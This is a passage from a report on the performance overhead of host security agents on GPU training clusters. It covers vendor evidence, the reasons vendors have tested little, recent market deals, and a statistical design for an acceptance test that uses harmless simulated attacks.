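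Cisco (2026) tested a more realistic software stack in a lab, running Tetragon on four servers with 16 GPUs in total. One of the lab's two clusters sent 130,000 to 160,000 security and network events a day to the central log system, or fewer than two per second. The servers answered questions using stored documents and didn't train a model, and Cisco left their fast GPU-to-GPU network unused, so the test couldn't measure whether Tetragon delays collective operations between nodes.

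Broader evidence for eBPF doesn't show how it performs in GPU training either. SecurityBrief Asia's *eBPF report shows efficiency, security gains at scale* (2026) summarizes production results from companies including Cloudflare, Netflix and ByteDance. They include network throughput, log volume and how fast SentinelOne stops ransomware, but the article doesn't describe any of them as coming from a GPU training job.

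### CPU use and step time

A vendor's average CPU figure can be accurate but nearly useless for a training cluster. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one GPU's process runs 0.3 ms late in every 100 ms training step. On a 1,000-GPU job, that wastes more than 70 GPU-hours a day. If a background program caused the delay by using one core of a 128-core server for 0.3 ms per step, it would slow the job by 0.3% but use only about 0.002% of the server's CPU time, which an administrator would barely see.

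Zheng and colleagues also describe a case at Alibaba where one process entered every collective operation 0.6 ms late. Nvidia's monitoring tool showed all the GPUs 100% busy, and the operator spent two days following a false lead. The cause was network interrupts on a CPU core that also ran a communication thread. A security agent on a core like that could cause the same symptoms, but an agent that uses 2% of the CPU on otherwise idle cores might barely slow the job.

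Security vendors haven't published comparisons of training speed with and without their products, but developers of performance tools have done so for theirs. *EROICA* (2025) presents a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and compares average step times with and without it on production jobs of 3,072 and 3,400 GPUs. The main overhead was a single delay of about 20 seconds while the profiler generated its data. A security vendor could run the same comparison if a customer agreed.

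Two other systems collect data continuously. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent tool, unrelated to Nvidia's DOCA Argus, that has run for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, with a reported overhead below 2%. Alibaba's SysOM-AI uses eBPF on more than 80,000 GPUs, and Zheng and colleagues report an overhead below 0.4%. They measured 0.33% on just two A100 GPUs, so although the large deployment shows that the tool is practical, its overhead across thousands of nodes could be different.

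Both tools sample running programs and record GPU kernels far more often than a selective security sensor would record logins or process starts, so a low-overhead security sensor seems achievable. But neither tool scans files, blocks actions or makes programs wait for a verdict, which are probably the more disruptive things an endpoint agent does.

### Why vendors have tested so little

Many likely buyers don't want an agent on these nodes. A SecurityWeek column argues that host-based agents make no sense on GPU clusters, where each percentage point of efficiency is a competitive advantage. It also says that some operators quietly turn security off on critical compute nodes. Wilson similarly wrote that an agent that slowed a supercomputer by even one or two percent had little chance of adoption. A vendor has little reason to publish a careful measurement if a 1.5% slowdown would lose the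 sale.

Testing is also expensive, though perhaps less so than vendors' silence suggests. Renting 1,024 GPUs for 16 hours would cost about $49,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. A large security company could afford that once, but repeating the test for every new kernel, GPU driver and agent release would be much harder to justify, and smaller vendors might not manage it at all.

Pricing probably makes this worse. Vendors mostly charge per endpoint, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with eight per node earns them fees for only about 1,250 endpoints. Pricing by CPU core would raise the vendor's income, but the customer would pay for many cores that do little during training. This explanation is based more on arithmetic than on evidence, because the searches found no public price list or vendor's account of its testing costs.

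The customers best able to pay often build their own tools. Meta wrote its own security sensors, and Alibaba and Tencent wrote their own performance monitors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that AI labs and data center operators must either treat training clusters like traditional data centers or improvise their own controls. Without a common standard, vendors can't satisfy every buyer with a single test. The report also says that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not be feasible at the data rates of AI training.

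### Signs of a market

Recent deals suggest that the shortage of buyers may be ending. In November 2025, CrowdStrike and CoreWeave announced a broader partnership, which CrowdStrike says covers the systems where customers build, train and deploy AI. CrowdStrike made the Nebius deal in March 2026 and also agreed that month to connect Falcon to an AI test lab run by World Wide Technology, a US technology company. In October, Mboizi (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike and Nvidia Target AI Agent Threats* that CrowdStrike had also expanded its partnership with Nvidia.

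Nvidia is investing more in security. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that products from Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet already run on Nvidia's security platforms. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the AI Factory*, for instance, describes feeding DOCA Argus data into the company's analysis system. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration Nvidia and Eclypsium worked on together, which showed how compromised infrastructure could alter a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

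These deals are good evidence of demand, but much of the activity concerns AI agents or network cards rather than host sensors on training nodes. For now, operators have to run their own tests. World Wide Technology's lab may be the most useful part of these deals for buyers, because a lab that serves many customers could spread the cost of testing among them.

### A fair acceptance test

Before running the same training job with and without the agent, the operator should check the nodes' health. *Guard* (2026) reports that monitoring node health and choosing better nodes shortened training steps by 7 seconds on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. If a failing node were used only in the runs with the agent, the operator could wrongly attribute a delay of that size to the agent.

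The runs should come in pairs, with a coin toss to decide which run in each pair has the agent on. Otherwise, a busy network in the afternoon could affect only the runs with the agent on, or only those with it off. Wilson's four eight-node runs are too few to establish much. When they are paired in the order they ran, the runs in each pair differ by about 1.5%, but in opposite directions. When they are paired by speed, one pair shows a 0.21% loss and the other a 0.05% gain.

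The number of runs depends on how much the job's speed normally varies. If s is the standard deviation between identical runs and d is the smallest slowdown the operator wants to detect, then a standard approximation gives:

runs needed with the agent, and again without it ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of size d, with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is none.

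| Normal variation between runs | Runs of each kind to detect a 0.5% slowdown | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 2% | 256 | 64 | 16 |
| 4% | 1,024 | 256 | 64 |

Halving the normal variation cuts the number of runs needed by three quarters, so looking for quiet, healthy nodes soon saves more time than it takes. Operators can also switch the agent on and off at random within one long job, which keeps the nodes and network paths the same. They need to confirm that switching it off removes its kernel hooks as well as its daemon.

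If results vary by 1% between runs and the goal is to detect a 1% slowdown, the test needs 32 runs. At half an hour each on 128 eight-GPU nodes, they use 16,384 GPU-hours. A 1% slowdown on 10,000 GPUs would waste 216,000 GPU-hours in 90 days, so the test is well worth running before a large deployment. A good result on 128 nodes may not hold on 1,250, so the operator should repeat the comparison early in the first full-size job.

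The operator should record how long every training step takes in each run. The median shows the effect on a typical step, and the 99th percentile shows the effect on the slowest 1%. Both can miss a rare, long pause. If an agent adds 5 seconds to one step in 200, and steps normally take one second, the job runs 2.5% slower while the median and the 99th percentile may not change. The operator should also compare total run time. Some of the runs with the agent on should include a full scan and a rule update.

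A fast agent that detects nothing is no use, so the test also needs harmless simulated attacks. These could include:

- starting a shell from inside a training container
- becoming root with a test account
- opening a dummy checkpoint with an unfamiliar program and copying it to another server
- opening an SSH tunnel
- stopping the agent's own daemon

Someone who didn't write the detection rules should choose the attacks and when they happen. The attacks should take place under full training load, but in separate runs so that they don't distort the speed comparison. For each attack, the operator should record whether an alert appeared, how long it took, and whether it identified the right process and job. False alarms from the ordinary training job and lost events also count against the agent.

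The operator should set the acceptable slowdown before seeing the test results. Wilson would widely recommend eBPF monitoring that slowed a supercomputer by less than 1%, recommend it only in some circumstances between 1% and 3%, and revise it above 3%. An AI company could reasonably accept a larger slowdown on nodes that hold valuable weights. Reporting the slowdown as a range, such as 0.2% to 0.8%, would show whether the test was precise enough to support the decision.
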